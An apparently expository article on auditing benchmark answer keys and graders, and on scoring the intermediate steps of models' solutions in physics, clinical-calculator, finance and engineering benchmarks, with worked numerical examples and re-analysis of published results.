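Even when the answer key is correct, a grader can fail to recognise a right answer. A question in the physics benchmark PHYBench asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P. The reference answer is √6P/18, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows that the two are equal. PHYBench's program scores an answer by how many edits would turn one expression into the other, and it gave the model's answer a score of zero.

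Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 100 PHYBench questions with public solutions. The program rejected every attempt at 56 of them. Physicists then reviewed these failures and those from three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions rejected | Grader at fault | Question or key at fault | Model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 40 | 13 | 3 |
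| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 48 | 26 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| HLE, physics questions | 98 | 4 | 86 | 8 |

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use fixed rules to compare expressions, and the grader was their main source of faults. UGPhysics and HLE use a language model to judge whether answers are equivalent, and most of their faults were in the questions or the answer key.

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on PHYBench rose from 26.50% to 90.23% after the researchers dropped the benchmark's 13 faulty questions and replaced its grading program with a language-model judge. How much of this 64-point rise came from the answer key depends on which correction is applied first. Dropping the 13 questions first would raise the score to at most 30.5% (26.5 correct answers out of 87). Changing the grader first, with the 13 questions still counted as failures, would raise it to 78.5%, and dropping them would then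 add the last 12 points. The faulty questions therefore explain roughly 4 to 12 points, and the change of grader roughly 52 to 60. Some of the rise attributed to the grader may instead come from better answers by the model, because the second score came from new attempts with a different prompt.

Deciding whether an error lies in the grader or the answer key also takes judgement. Two reviewers labelled 196 of the questions across the four benchmarks and disagreed on 56. In 34 of those cases, they disagreed about whether the grader or the question was at fault. A third review settled the disagreements.

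The physicists reviewed only rejected answers, so this audit could find marks the model had unfairly lost but not marks it had unfairly gained. A wrong answer that matched a wrong key still counted as correct.

### When two versions of a formula disagree

Some disagreements with the key are not clearly anyone's mistake, because a formula can have several versions. MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease, helps decide who gets a transplant first. The original version uses bilirubin, creatinine and INR, a measure of blood clotting. MELD-Na adds sodium, and MELD 3.0 also adds albumin and sex. For example, a woman might have a bilirubin of 3.0 mg/dL, a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, an INR of 1.5, a sodium of 132 mEq/L and an albumin of 2.8 g/dL. She would score 17 on the original MELD, 21 on MELD-Na and 22 on MELD 3.0.

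If the question names a version of a formula, using a different one is an error, even if it is newer. Krohn-Grimberghe lists replacing MELD-Na with MELD 3.0 among the corrections to the benchmark's code, but that is a correction only if the question changes too. When a question asks for this woman's MELD-Na score, the correct answer is 21, whichever version hospitals now use.

A question is underspecified if it does not name a version and the versions give different answers. The 2009 and 2021 CKD-EPI equations give different eGFRs for the 60-year-old man, and the 2009 equation gives a third, 68.7, with its adjustment for Black patients. Until someone adds the year to the question, the grader should accept each version's answer separately. A single range from 17 to 22 for the MELD patient would also accept 18, 19 and 20, which no version gives.

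Wang and colleagues tell the judge that checks formulas to accept any valid variant listed in the reference. This works when the question leaves the choice of variant open. But the instruction also covers separate formulas for men and women, where only the formula for the patient's sex is correct.

A formula that matches no published version is an error under any reading of the question. The sodium answer of 135.43 is an example, because its formula combined Katz's coefficient with the full glucose value.

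Guidelines raise the same problem as formulas. Doctors convert opioid doses to an equivalent dose of morphine, and Ye and colleagues report that older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a factor of 12 for methadone doses above 60 mg a day. The current factor is 4.7, but some states' documents still follow the old rule. A methadone dose of 70 mg a day converts to 840 mg of morphine under the old rule and 329 mg under the current one. In physics, Ansari's reviewers found a question about magnetic spins that did not specify which of two common conventions it used, and the two conventions gave energies that differed by a factor of four.

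The time of a measurement can also be unclear. In one of Krohn-Grimberghe's examples, a man's creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The Cockcroft-Gault equation gives a clearance of 60.6 with the earlier value and 30.3 with the later one. Krohn-Grimberghe counts using the earlier value as a mistake, because the rule is to take values from the first emergency visit or hospital admission. That rule is reasonable, but Ye and colleagues found that the benchmark's questions rarely specify a time. When a question doesn't, a grader should not count using the outpatient value as a reasoning error.

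### An audit procedure

These audits suggest a procedure for checking a key before scoring any steps.

1. **Recompute from primary sources.** Choose one release of the benchmark and record its version number. For each question, find the publication that defines the formula and calculate the answer without looking at the existing one. If the question leaves the version, time or unit open, rewrite it first.
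2. **Unit-test each formula.** A unit test runs code on inputs with a known result. For a clinical score, switch on one criterion at a time and check that the total changes. A patient with only liver disease would have exposed the misspelling in the Charlson code. Test both sides of each threshold too, such as gradients of 349, 350, 499 and 500 for APACHE II.
3. **Check units and signs.** Compare the unit in the question with the unit in the key, and look for impossible values such as an albumin of 17.1. One HLE question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither can be negative, but the reference answer was −√2. The correct answer was 2 − √2.
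4. **Run the grader on the key.** Every reference answer should pass, and so should the same answer in an equivalent form. This would have caught the reversed limits and the rejected rope tension.
5. **Have experts review disagreements.** Two experts should work on each case without seeing the existing answers, with a third to settle differences. They should also review a random sample of undisputed cases, including some where a model got credit, because a mistake that the key and the model share produces no disagreement.
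6. **Allow "cannot be computed" as an answer.** Tell the model that it may give this answer, and credit it only where the experts agree. It applies when an input is missing, as with the albumin, and when the formula does not fit the patient. One MedCalc-Bench question asks for a correction for high glucose in a woman whose glucose was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The reference answer was 139.392, but there was no high glucose to correct for. Ye and colleagues recommend keeping such cases with a corrected key instead of deleting them, so that the benchmark also tests whether a model notices when it should not calculate.

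## Scoring formula, inputs, arithmetic and answer separately

For MedCalc-Bench, Wang and colleagues devised separate checks of the formula, inputs, arithmetic and final answer. Another language model, the judge, marks each part correct or incorrect. If the answer key is sound, a grader can use these checks to see which part of a calculation went wrong.

### The four checks

The pipeline needs three reference items for each question: the correct formula or scoring rule, the correct inputs and the answer. Wang and colleagues built a library of the formulas and rules for the 55 calculators, and took the inputs and answers from MedCalc-Bench. The model under test writes its solution in four labelled parts. The judge, a DeepSeek model, gets a separate request for each part and replies with "Correct" or "Incorrect" and a short reason. For the 940 cases left after the clean-up, this takes 3,760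 requests for each model and prompt.

| Check | What the judge receives | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The model's formula and the reference formula | It agrees with the reference or with any valid variant listed there; extra detail is allowed |
| Inputs | The model's list of values and the correct list | Every value on the correct list is present or implied, after unit conversion |
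| Arithmetic | Only the model's calculation | Every operation is right, whatever the formula and inputs |
| Final answer | The model's answer and the reference answer | The two agree after unit conversion, whatever the steps |

A solution passes only if it passes all four checks, on its formula, inputs, arithmetic and answer. Its score is F × I × C × A, where each factor is 1 if the solution passes that check and 0 if it fails.

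Wang and colleagues don't show the reference to the judge of the arithmetic, to avoid biasing it. In the sodium case, a judge that saw the correct answer of 137.248 might have marked 0.016 × 527 = 8.432 as wrong, although the multiplication is right. A judge could also overlook an arithmetic error because the final answer matched the reference. But without the reference, the judge has to redo the arithmetic itself, which a program could do more reliably.

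Wang and colleagues' description of the checks differs from the prompts they print, so anyone rebuilding the pipeline has to choose between them. They describe a check that fails any solution with an invented input, but in the prompt they tell the judge to accept extra values, so a solution that lists every correct input plus an invented one passes.

The tolerance also differs between the description and the prompts. The description gives the strict MDCalc rule, but the prompt for the final answer requires the judge to accept rounding to the nearest whole number and "reasonable computational deviations". If a model rounds the creatinine early and gets a kidney clearance of 51.17 instead of 51.31, its answer fails the stated rule but would probably pass under the prompt. The prompt for the arithmetic also allows small rounding differences. The instructions for the human annotators allow ±0.05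 for an answer such as 10.6512, ten times the ±0.005 in the description. It would be safer for a program to compare the final answers, using a tolerance chosen for each question, and for the judge to check only the formula and the inputs.

The four checks also never compare the formula a model states with the one it uses, because the prompts, as printed, give the judge one part of the solution at a time. Suppose a patient has a sodium of 127 and a glucose of 300. A model could correctly state the Hillier equation, sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100), list both inputs correctly, and then calculate 127 + 0.016 × 300 = 131.8. The arithmetic is right, and the answer is also right because the wrong coefficient and the missing subtraction cancel out at this glucose. The solution would pass all four checks. Wang and colleagues told their human annotators to look at both the stated formula and the one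 used in the calculation. An automatic version could show the arithmetic judge the model's own formula and inputs and ask whether the calculation follows from them, without showing it the reference.

### Eight types of error

A failed check shows where a mistake is but not what kind it is. Wang and colleagues therefore defined eight types of error and wrote a separate yes-or-no prompt for each, which a second DeepSeek model answers.

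| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | Writing a heart-rate correction as QT + 154 × 1 − RR instead of QT + 154 × (1 − RR) |
| Wrong value taken from the notes | Reading a heart rate of 76 as 176 |
| Clinical misinterpretation | Assuming there is no fluid in a "diffusely distended" abdomen, which suggests mild fluid build-up and earns an extra point |
| Missing input | Calculating without the patient's weight when the formula needs it |
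| Missing or misused adjustment | Leaving out the factor of 0.85 for a woman in the Cockcroft-Gault equation |
| Unit conversion error | Using a creatinine of 134 μmol/L as 134 mg/dL |
| Arithmetic error | Adding 1 + 2 + 1 and getting 5 |
| Rounding error | Rounding an intermediate value so early that the final answer falls outside the tolerance |

The error types overlap. Wang and colleagues give the confusion of μmol/L with mg/dL as an example of both a wrong value and a unit error, and leaving out the factor for women could also count as a wrong formula. The error judge found 2,460 errors in the 940 step-by-step solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. That is 2.6 errors per solution, but the total counts some mistakes twice.

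The counts are more useful for comparing the same type of error under different conditions. When Wang and colleagues gave the Llama model the formula in a worked example from the same calculator, formula errors fell from 757 to 295, but arithmetic errors rose slightly, from 426 to 455.

The final-answer check is needed alongside the others because the formula judge accepts any listed variant. The judge can therefore pass the men's formula, which omits the factor for women, when the calculation is for a woman. If the inputs and arithmetic are also right, only the final-answer check catches the mistake.

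### Conditional correctness and first-error rate

Wang and colleagues use two measures to compare the steps. The conditional correctness of a step is the probability that it is right, given that all earlier steps are right. Its first-error rate is the share of failed solutions in which it is the first step to fail. The table shows both measures for 100 invented solutions, 60 that pass every check and 40 that fail.

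| Step | Solutions with no earlier error | Pass | Fail | Conditional correctness | First-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80/100 = 80% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Inputs | 80 | 72 | 8 | 72/80 = 90% | 8/40 = 20% |
| Arithmetic | 72 | 63 | 9 | 63/72 = 87.5% | 9/40 = 22.5% |
| Final answer | 63 | 60 | 3 | 60/63 = 95.2% | 3/40 = 7.5% |

Multiplying the four conditional correctness values gives the accuracy, 60%, and the first-error rates add up to 100%. The three solutions in the last row that fail only on the final answer are worth checking, because the model may have copied its result wrongly or calculated with a value it had not listed, or the reference answer may be wrong.

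For the first step, a simple equation connects the two measures. Let p be the conditional correctness of the formula and A the overall accuracy. No step comes before the formula, so p is just the share of solutions with a right formula. A share 1 − p of all solutions fail at the formula, and a share 1 − A fail somewhere. Every solution in the first group is also in the second, so

first-error rate = (1 − p) / (1 − A)

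In the invented table, this share is 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. For a later step, the numerator is the product of the conditional correctness values of all earlier steps, multiplied by one minus the step's own value. For the inputs, the share is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.4, or 20%.

Readers can use the equation to check published results. Wang and colleagues built a repair system that looks up the formula in a library before the model starts calculating, and they ran it with and without the lookup. The accuracy with the lookup matches their main result for GPT-4o-mini.

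| | With formula lookup | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.68% | 25.64% |
| Conditional correctness of the formula | 92.66% | 46.49% |
| First-error rate of the formula | 20.78% | 71.96% |

Both columns are consistent:

- with the lookup: (1 − 0.9266) / (1 − 0.6468) = 0.0734 / 0.3532 = 20.78%
- without it: (1 − 0.4649) / (1 − 0.2564) = 0.5351 / 0.7436 = 71.96%

However, Wang and colleagues misread their own table when they write that conditional correctness falls to 7.34% without the lookup. The table gives 46.49%. The 7.34% is the share of formulas that were wrong *with* the lookup (100% minus 92.66%). It can't be the share that were right without it, because 25.64% of the solutions passed every check and so had a correct formula. Putting 7.34% into the equation would also give an impossible first-error rate of 125%.

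The lookup reduced the number of wrong formulas from 503 to 69 out of 940. That is 434 fewer, but only 367 more solutions passed, because some solutions with a newly correct formula failed at a later step. A step's first-error rate therefore doesn't predict how many solutions will pass once that step is fixed.

The first-error rate can also be misleading about the later steps. Their share of first errors rose from 28% without the lookup to 79% with it, although the model got better at them. Among solutions with the right formula, 55.1% passed the remaining checks without the lookup and 69.8% with it. The share rose because, with the lookup, so few solutions failed at the formula. Conditional correctness is the better measure of how well a model performs a step, while the first-error rate is more useful for deciding what to fix next.

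### The fall from 62.7% to 43.6%

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 62.7% to 43.6% under stepwise evaluation. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step without a worked example, it passed all four checks on 43.07% of the rule-based cases and 43.93% of the equation-based ones. These percentages correspond to 146 of 339 cases and 264 of 601, or 410 of 940 in total, which gives the 43.6%.

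The 62.7% appears only in the abstract, and its source is unclear. GPT-4o's overall scores under the paper's other prompts range from 17.8% to 59.6%, so none of them matches. The figure does not come from the original MedCalc-Bench results either, where the best score was GPT-4's 50.9%. Krohn-Grimberghe repeats both numbers in a list of published results without explaining the 62.7%.

The 62.7% was probably GPT-4o's final-answer score under the original 5% rule, but even if so, it could come from either version of the data.

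If GPT-4o's final-answer score comes from the 940 cleaned cases, the model got credit for 589 answers. Only 410 solutions passed the four checks, so about 30% of the credited answers lost their credit, assuming both scores came from the same solutions. The clean-up would then explain none of the drop in score.

If GPT-4o's score under the old grading rules comes from the original 1,048 cases, the model got credit for 657 answers. The clean-up removed 108 cases, including 46 with reversed limits that no answer could satisfy, so it removed at most 62 credited answers. That leaves 595 to 657 credited answers in the remaining 940 cases, or 63.3% to 69.9%. On this assumption, the clean-up raised the score, and the new grading rules lowered it by 20 to 26 points instead of 19.

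A separate measurement suggests that GPT-4o's score may fall much less under stepwise scoring. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MedCalc-R1*, tested GPT-4o on 1,048 MedCalc-Bench cases, scoring only the final answer, with a tolerance. It got 423 right (40.36%). Even if all 423 were among the 940 cases kept after the clean-up, its score on those 940 would be 45.0%, only 1.4 points above the stepwise result.

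The 19-point fall is weak evidence of how many errors final-answer scoring hides, because the two teams may have used different prompts and versions of GPT-4o. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised the share of cases on which GPT-4o passed all four checks from 43.6% to 57.1%. If the 62.7% also came from a prompt with a worked example, the fall would be only 5.6 points. The sodium case still shows that final-answer scoring hides some errors.

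The published numbers do not separate the effect of the step checks from that of the stricter tolerance. The sodium solution, for example, fails both the formula check and the ±0.005 rule. Breaking down the 62.7% by question type would help, because the original benchmark already required an exact match in the 339 cases with rule-based scores. A stricter tolerance could not have lowered GPT-4o's result on those cases, so any fall there would have to come from the step checks, the clean-up or the change from a program to a judge.

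A better test would score one saved set of solutions four times.

| Score | Cases | Tolerance | Checks on formula, inputs and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original 1,048 | 5% | No |
| 2 | Cleaned 940 | 5% | No |
| 3 | Cleaned 940 | 5% | Yes |
| 4 | Cleaned 940 | Strict | Yes |

The change from score 1 to score 2 measures the effect of the clean-up, from 2 to 3 the effect of the step checks, and from 3 to 4 the effect of the tolerance. A solution that fails two rules counts only towards the one applied first. In this order, the sodium solution would count towards the step checks. Reporting how many solutions fail both the step checks and the strict tolerance would solve this problem.

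### Errors carried forward

A mistake in one step often affects later steps. Examiners who mark "error carried forward" give credit for correct work based on an earlier wrong result. Wang and colleagues' arithmetic check also does this. It passed the sodium calculation even though the formula was wrong. This contradicts their formal description of the pipeline, in which a step can be correct only if the previous step is correct.

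A grader can instead stop at the first error and fail everything after it. Both methods give the same overall score, because a solution has to pass every check anyway, but they give different pictures of the individual steps. Suppose that 5 of the 20 invented solutions with a wrong formula also have wrong inputs. Then three different numbers can describe the model's skill with inputs:

- 87% of all solutions have the right inputs.
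- 90% of those with the right formula have the right inputs.
- 72% of all solutions have both the right formula and the right inputs.

Someone who compares the 87% from one paper with the 72% from another could mistake a difference in method for a difference in ability. First-error rates also depend on the order of the checks. If the grader checked the inputs before the formula, the first error would be an input error in 13 of the 40 failed solutions instead of 8, and a formula error in 15 instead of 20.

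One mistake can still count twice when the checks are separate. If a question asks for the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which needs the patient's weight, a model that uses the CKD-EPI equation instead will probably leave the weight out. It then fails the inputs check as well as the formula check, even if it misread nothing. Conditional correctness avoids this by counting only solutions with the right formula. But those solutions may come disproportionately from easier questions, which would make the model look better at handling inputs than it is.

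The most flexible approach is to run all four checks on every solution and save the results. Anyone can later calculate the stop-at-first-error scores from the full results, but not the other way round. Stopping early doesn't save many requests to the judge. The invented solutions would need 315 instead of 400.

### A Chinese benchmark that stops at the first error

*CMedCalc-Bench* (Zhang, Zhu and Wu, 2025) uses the stop-at-first-error approach. It has 1,143 cases in Chinese for 69 calculators. Besides equations and point scores, it includes classifications based on a description, such as grading heart failure by how much activity brings on symptoms.

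GPT-4o judges the solutions in four stages: recalling the formula or criteria, extracting the inputs, converting units, and calculating or classifying. A failure at one stage invalidates the later ones. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues check unit conversion separately, but they combine the arithmetic and the final answer in one stage. They also keep the 5% tolerance for most equations.

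The published scores are cumulative, so they can be converted into the two measures. These are the results for GPT-4o on the 585 equation cases, without a worked example.

| Stage | Passed this and all earlier stages | Conditional correctness | First-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 60.00% | 60.0% | 79.1% |
| Inputs | 58.12% | 96.9% | 3.7% |
| Units | 57.09% | 98.2% | 2.0% |
| Calculation | 49.40% | 86.5% | 15.2% |

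About four-fifths of the failures begin at the formula, where the score drops from 100% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues call the final stage the bottleneck because the largest drop between two stages comes there, but they don't count this first drop. In all 30 combinations they report (five models, three types of question and two prompts), more solutions fail at the formula or criteria than at the final stage.

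A larger problem is that the last column of their stage scores is identical to the final-answer score in all 30 combinations. If an early error really invalidated the later stages, the two could match only if every credited answer had error-free working. The last column is far more likely to be the final-answer score itself. In that case, the benchmark shows where failed solutions go wrong but can't reveal false positives. It would also understate the failures at the calculation stage, because some of the 49.40% would have failed an earlier stage.

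One of Zhang and colleagues' examples of a calculation error should have earned credit under their 5% tolerance. GPT-4o had to estimate a 38-year-old's normal blood oxygen pressure when lying down and when sitting up. For lying down, it calculated 103.5 − 0.42 × 38 as 89.34 instead of 87.54. That answer was off by about 2% and the one for sitting up by about 0.1%, so both were within the tolerance.

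In another example, a wrong formula gives an answer outside the tolerance for one patient but would give one inside it for another. Winters' formula predicts the carbon dioxide pressure expected in a patient's blood when it is too acidic. The correct version is 1.5 × bicarbonate + 8, but GPT-4o used 1.2 × bicarbonate + 15. The patient's bicarbonate was 16.1, so GPT-4o got 34.32 instead of 32.15, which is 6.7% too high and fails. With a bicarbonate of 18, the same formula would give 36.6 instead of 35.0, which is 4.6% too high and would pass.

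Errors in the answer key may also affect these results. Zhang and colleagues adapted 331 of their cases, or 29%, from translated MedCalc-Bench examples. Physicians reviewed the data, and two annotators independently labelled all of it before a senior annotator settled their 186 disagreements. But physicians had also reviewed MedCalc-Bench, and many errors remained in it.

CMedCalc-Bench also tests whether a model correctly refuses to calculate when information is missing or contradictory, which the four checks do not cover. Zhang and colleagues wrote 400 such cases. GPT-4o refused 52.6% of them when reasoning step by step, but only 47.6% when it also had a worked example. The same kind of example had raised its score on ordinary equations from 49.4% to 59.7%. When the worked example was itself a refusal, DeepSeek-V3 refused 88.0% of the impossible cases, up from 64.3% with an ordinary example.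 But such an example might also make a model refuse questions it could answer, which the refusal rate on impossible cases does not measure.

### Whether to test the formula at all

Krohn-Grimberghe also found that formulas were the main difficulty, but did so by removing obstacles instead of labelling errors. Supplying the formula added roughly 30 points. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes another 5 to 13 points to arithmetic and only 3 to 5 to taking the right inputs from the notes.

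Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that the benchmark mostly tests the wrong thing. Doctors look up the APACHE II formula, so forgetting it does not make them incompetent, but taking the wrong laboratory value from a chart is a failure. Krohn-Grimberghe proposes giving the model the formula and a way to run calculations, then scoring the inputs and the final answer separately.

Supplying the formula suits tests of a model that will work with a medical calculator. It is less suitable for testing a chatbot that people ask directly for a corrected sodium, because the chatbot has to provide the formula itself, and most of the failures begin at that step. Supplying the formula also removes a decision that requires judgement, choosing the right formula for the patient. A benchmark could keep that decision without testing memory by supplying several formulas, such as Cockcroft-Gault and both versions of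 CKD-EPI, and scoring which one the model picks.

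## Other ways to score intermediate steps

Separate checks on the formula, inputs, arithmetic and answer suit a medical calculator, which usually applies one formula to one set of inputs. Problems in finance, engineering and physics often chain several formulas, and the number of steps varies by question. To score these problems, evaluators compare the working with a reference solution, look for certain intermediate values, ask a judge to grade each step, or have a computer run the calculation or check a proof.

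### Matching steps to a reference solution

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) presents a financial benchmark built from 290 templates. Each template is a short program that picks random numbers, writes a question and works out every step of the solution. The scoring method, ChainEval, compares the model's steps with the program's.

For each pair of steps, one from the reference and one from the model, ChainEval calculates

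step score = similarity in meaning × match in value

A language model trained to compare sentences rates the similarity from 0 to 1. The match is 1 if the results of the two steps are within 5% of each other, and 0 otherwise. ChainEval then lines up the two solutions in order, choosing the pairing with the lowest total cost. If a pair costs one minus its step score, the alignment score is one minus the average cost. The final answer adds a little:

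ChainEval = 0.9 × alignment score + 0.1 × final-answer match

One FinChain template gives the amount an investor ended up with and asks how much of it was compound interest. Suppose the amount is $10,000 after two years at 6% a year, compounded twice a year. The reference solution has three steps:

1. Growth factor: 1.03⁴ = 1.125509
2. Initial investment: 10,000 / 1.125509 = 8,884.87
3. Interest: 10,000 − 8,884.87 = 1,115.13

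A model that wrongly uses simple interest gets a growth factor of 1 + 2 × 0.06 = 1.12, an investment of 8,928.57 and interest of 1,071.43. These are off by 0.5%, 0.5% and 3.9%, so all three count as matches. The table compares this solution with two others that use the right formula, assuming that steps with the same purpose have a similarity of 0.9.

| Solution | Step scores | Alignment | Answer | ChainEval |
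|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple interest | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | Right | 0.91 |
| Compound interest, steps 1 and 2 written as one | 0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.60 | Right | 0.64 |
| Compound interest, but 1,215.13 in step 3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | Wrong | 0.54 |

The solution with the wrong formula gets the highest score. The flawless one loses points only because it never writes down the growth factor.

To validate the method, Xie and colleagues asked finance experts to rate the reasoning in 100 solutions from five models. ChainEval's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.655, compared with 0.469 for ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words. But the experts' ratings of the reasoning correlated at more than 0.94 with their ratings of the final answer. The sample therefore contained few solutions with a right answer and bad reasoning, so it is a weak test of whether ChainEval can detect these false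 positives.

The tolerance also made little difference to the validation. The correlation was 0.64 with a tolerance of 5% and 0.59 with a tolerance of 75%, which would accept a step result a quarter of the correct size. ChainEval can evidently separate strong models from weak ones without checking the numbers closely.

The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. GPT-5-mini scored 67.2% on ChainEval, but a manual review of 200 of its solutions found no error in 80.5% of them. Sound steps lose points when their wording differs from the reference, so 67.2% does not mean that a third of the steps were wrong. Xie and colleagues suggest that some models' lower ChainEval scores show that a right answer doesn't always come from faithful reasoning. That is true in general, but differences in wording could explain much of the gap.

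### Tolerances inside the solution

Xie and colleagues justify their 5% tolerance on the grounds that auditors generally consider deviations below 5% immaterial. But a threshold for deciding whether an error matters to people who read a company's accounts does not help a grader decide whether a model used the right formula.

*RusFinChain* (Arabov, 2026), a Russian benchmark modelled on FinChain, keeps a 5% tolerance for the final answer but allows 15% on each step. Arabov's reason is that deviations may accumulate across steps. If they do, the final answer should have the wider tolerance, because it comes last.

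Eight small open models had an average step score of 0.65 on this benchmark, but only 29% of their final answers were correct. The step score, called F1, combines the share of the model's steps that match the reference with the share of reference steps that the model matched. Arabov calls the difference a "reasoning gap" and concludes that models reproduce the structure of a solution but fail in the final computation. Part of the gap may come from the tolerances, since the tolerance for steps is three times as wide as the one for final answers. The rest can be explained without any special weakness in the last step. If a model gets each of three steps right 65% of the time and needs all three for the answer, it will answer correctly 0.65³, or 27%, of the time.

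In one of Arabov's examples, a wrong formula gives an answer within the 5% tolerance. An investment earns 12.33% while inflation is 4.55%, and the question asks for the real return. The correct calculation is 1.1233 / 1.0455 − 1, or 7.44%. The model subtracted inflation from the investment's return and got 7.78%, which is 4.6% too high and should pass. Yet Arabov's table marks this answer as wrong, along with a tax bill that was only 0.4% too low. The scoring program may therefore have been stricter than the published rule, in which case the 29% is lower than the published rule would give.

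Arabov also replaces the pass-or-fail test with a sliding scale. If δ is the relative error, a step's value earns

exp(−δ² / (2 × 0.15²))

An error of 5% earns 0.95 and an error of 20% earns 0.41. A step with no number earns 0.5, so a model scores higher by leaving out a value than by giving one that is 20% off. Arabov argues for the new measures because they correlate better with final-answer correctness, at up to 0.48 compared with 0.385 for the original step score. But step scores are useful mainly where they differ from the final-answer score, so a higher correlation with it is a poor reason to prefer one.

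*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores intermediate steps much more strictly. The benchmark mostly tests financial forecasting, but it includes 30 calculation problems. An intermediate value passes only if it is within 0.2% of the reference and has the correct unit, and a problem's score is the share of its values that pass. In some problems, the model must also name the formula, which the benchmark scores separately.

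One of their problems asks for a company's value per share. The reference solution has five values:

- cost of equity: 2.4% + 1.06 × (9% − 2.4%) = 9.396%
- average cost of capital after tax: 0.66 × 9.396% + 0.34 × 4.4% × 0.75 = 7.32336%
- next year's free cash flow: 620 × 1.023 = 634.26 million yuan
- equity value: 634.26 / (0.0732336 − 0.023) − 1,400 = 11,226 million yuan
- value per share: 11,226 / 340 = 33.02 yuan

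Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 33.03 after some rounding, and all five of its values passed. If a model used this year's cash flow of 620 million without growing it, its value per share would be 32.18 yuan, 2.5% too low. With a 5% tolerance, all five values would still pass. With a 0.2% tolerance, the last three would fail and the model would score 2 out of 5.

The table applies the tolerances of these benchmarks, and of EngTrace, an engineering benchmark, to the simple-interest solution.

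| Benchmark | Tolerance | Growth factor, 0.49% off | Investment, 0.49% off | Interest, 3.9% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinChain | 5% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| RusFinChain | 15% on steps, 5% on the answer | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| EngTrace | 0.5% on steps, about 0.2% on the answer | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| FinForesight | 0.2% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A tight tolerance is practical here because a program computes the reference values and the questions include all the inputs. But it also makes the score more sensitive to how a model presents its work. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.89 on the 30 problems inside one research system and 0.21 inside another, though its knowledge of finance was presumably the same in both.

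### Looking for milestones

Matching whole steps penalises a model for dividing up its work differently from the reference solution. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) checks only for intermediate values, called milestones. Its 150 expert-certified templates cover five branches of engineering. A milestone is any value that the template computes and the reference solution states, but the question does not give. The model gets credit if the value appears anywhere in its response, within 0.5% and after allowing for a change of unit, regardless of the wording or the order of steps.

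When the program can't find a milestone, a language model decides whether the response reached it. This judge is given the correct value, so it doesn't have to solve the problem. It decides 11% to 24% of milestones, depending on the model under test. Another program recalculates every sum it can read in the response and flags results that don't follow from the numbers shown.

The final answers hardly separated the best of the eleven models, but their displayed arithmetic did.

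| Model | Final-answer score | Milestones reached | Correct answers with an arithmetic flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 89.9% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 92.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 89.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 89.2% | 23.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 81.2% | 14.7% |

Gull and colleagues point out that models that show more arithmetic have more chances to be flagged. This can explain only a small part of the difference between the top two, because the program could read 5.3 calculations per response from Claude and 3.3 from DeepSeek, while Claude's flag rate was 24 times as high. Experts confirmed 171 of the 189 flags they ruled on, but a flag can be for something as trivial as writing 2/3 as 0.66 instead of 0.67.

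Milestones also show how far a model got before it went wrong. The wrong answers of the four weakest models still contained 46% to 59% of the milestones, whereas chance matches would account for at most 17.5%. Claude Sonnet 5's wrong answers usually contained every milestone and went wrong only at the end.

The method can mark down a correct solution. One published template asks for the peak flow of storm water from land with two uses. Suppose 6 hectares have a runoff coefficient of 0.3, 4 hectares have one of 0.8, and rain falls at 60 mm an hour. The reference solution adds the areas to get 10 hectares, finds the average coefficient, 0.5, and calculates

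0.5 × 60 × 10 / 360 = 0.83 m³/s

A model could instead calculate the flow from each area, 0.30 and 0.53, and add them. This method is equally valid and gives the same answer, but it never uses the total area or the average coefficient, so it reaches only one of the three milestones and scores 1/3. The judge can label a milestone "not needed", but Gull and colleagues give no credit for that label because the judge also applies it to values that the model should have stated. Milestone coverage therefore measures how closely a model followed the reference route, and a low score does not by itself indicate an error.

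A wrong rule can also get full marks. Suppose a model writes that peak flow equals the coefficient times the rainfall times the *square* of the area, divided by 360, but then calculates 0.5 × 60 × 10 / 360, without squaring the area. Every number is right, and the result follows from the numbers shown. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers, and their automatic checks flagged none of them. Four language-model judges called at most about a third of them errors.

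The arithmetic check and a step-by-step judge also missed many natural errors. In solutions with correct answers, together they found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked. Gull and colleagues therefore treat the flags as a guide to which solutions a person should read.

### Grading the model's own derivation

A judge can avoid penalising alternative solutions by grading the steps the model actually took. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this in *PHYSELITE* for 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems, because such problems often have several valid solutions. The judge divides the model's response into key steps and scores each one 1, 0.5 or 0. The process score is the average of these scores. Three language models judge every response.

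Grok-4.2 had the best answer score (33.7%) and a process score of 47.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower answer score (28.1%) but a slightly higher process score (49.6%), although Claude was also one of the judges. Every model scored higher on process than on answers, since a derivation that fails halfway still earns marks for its first half.

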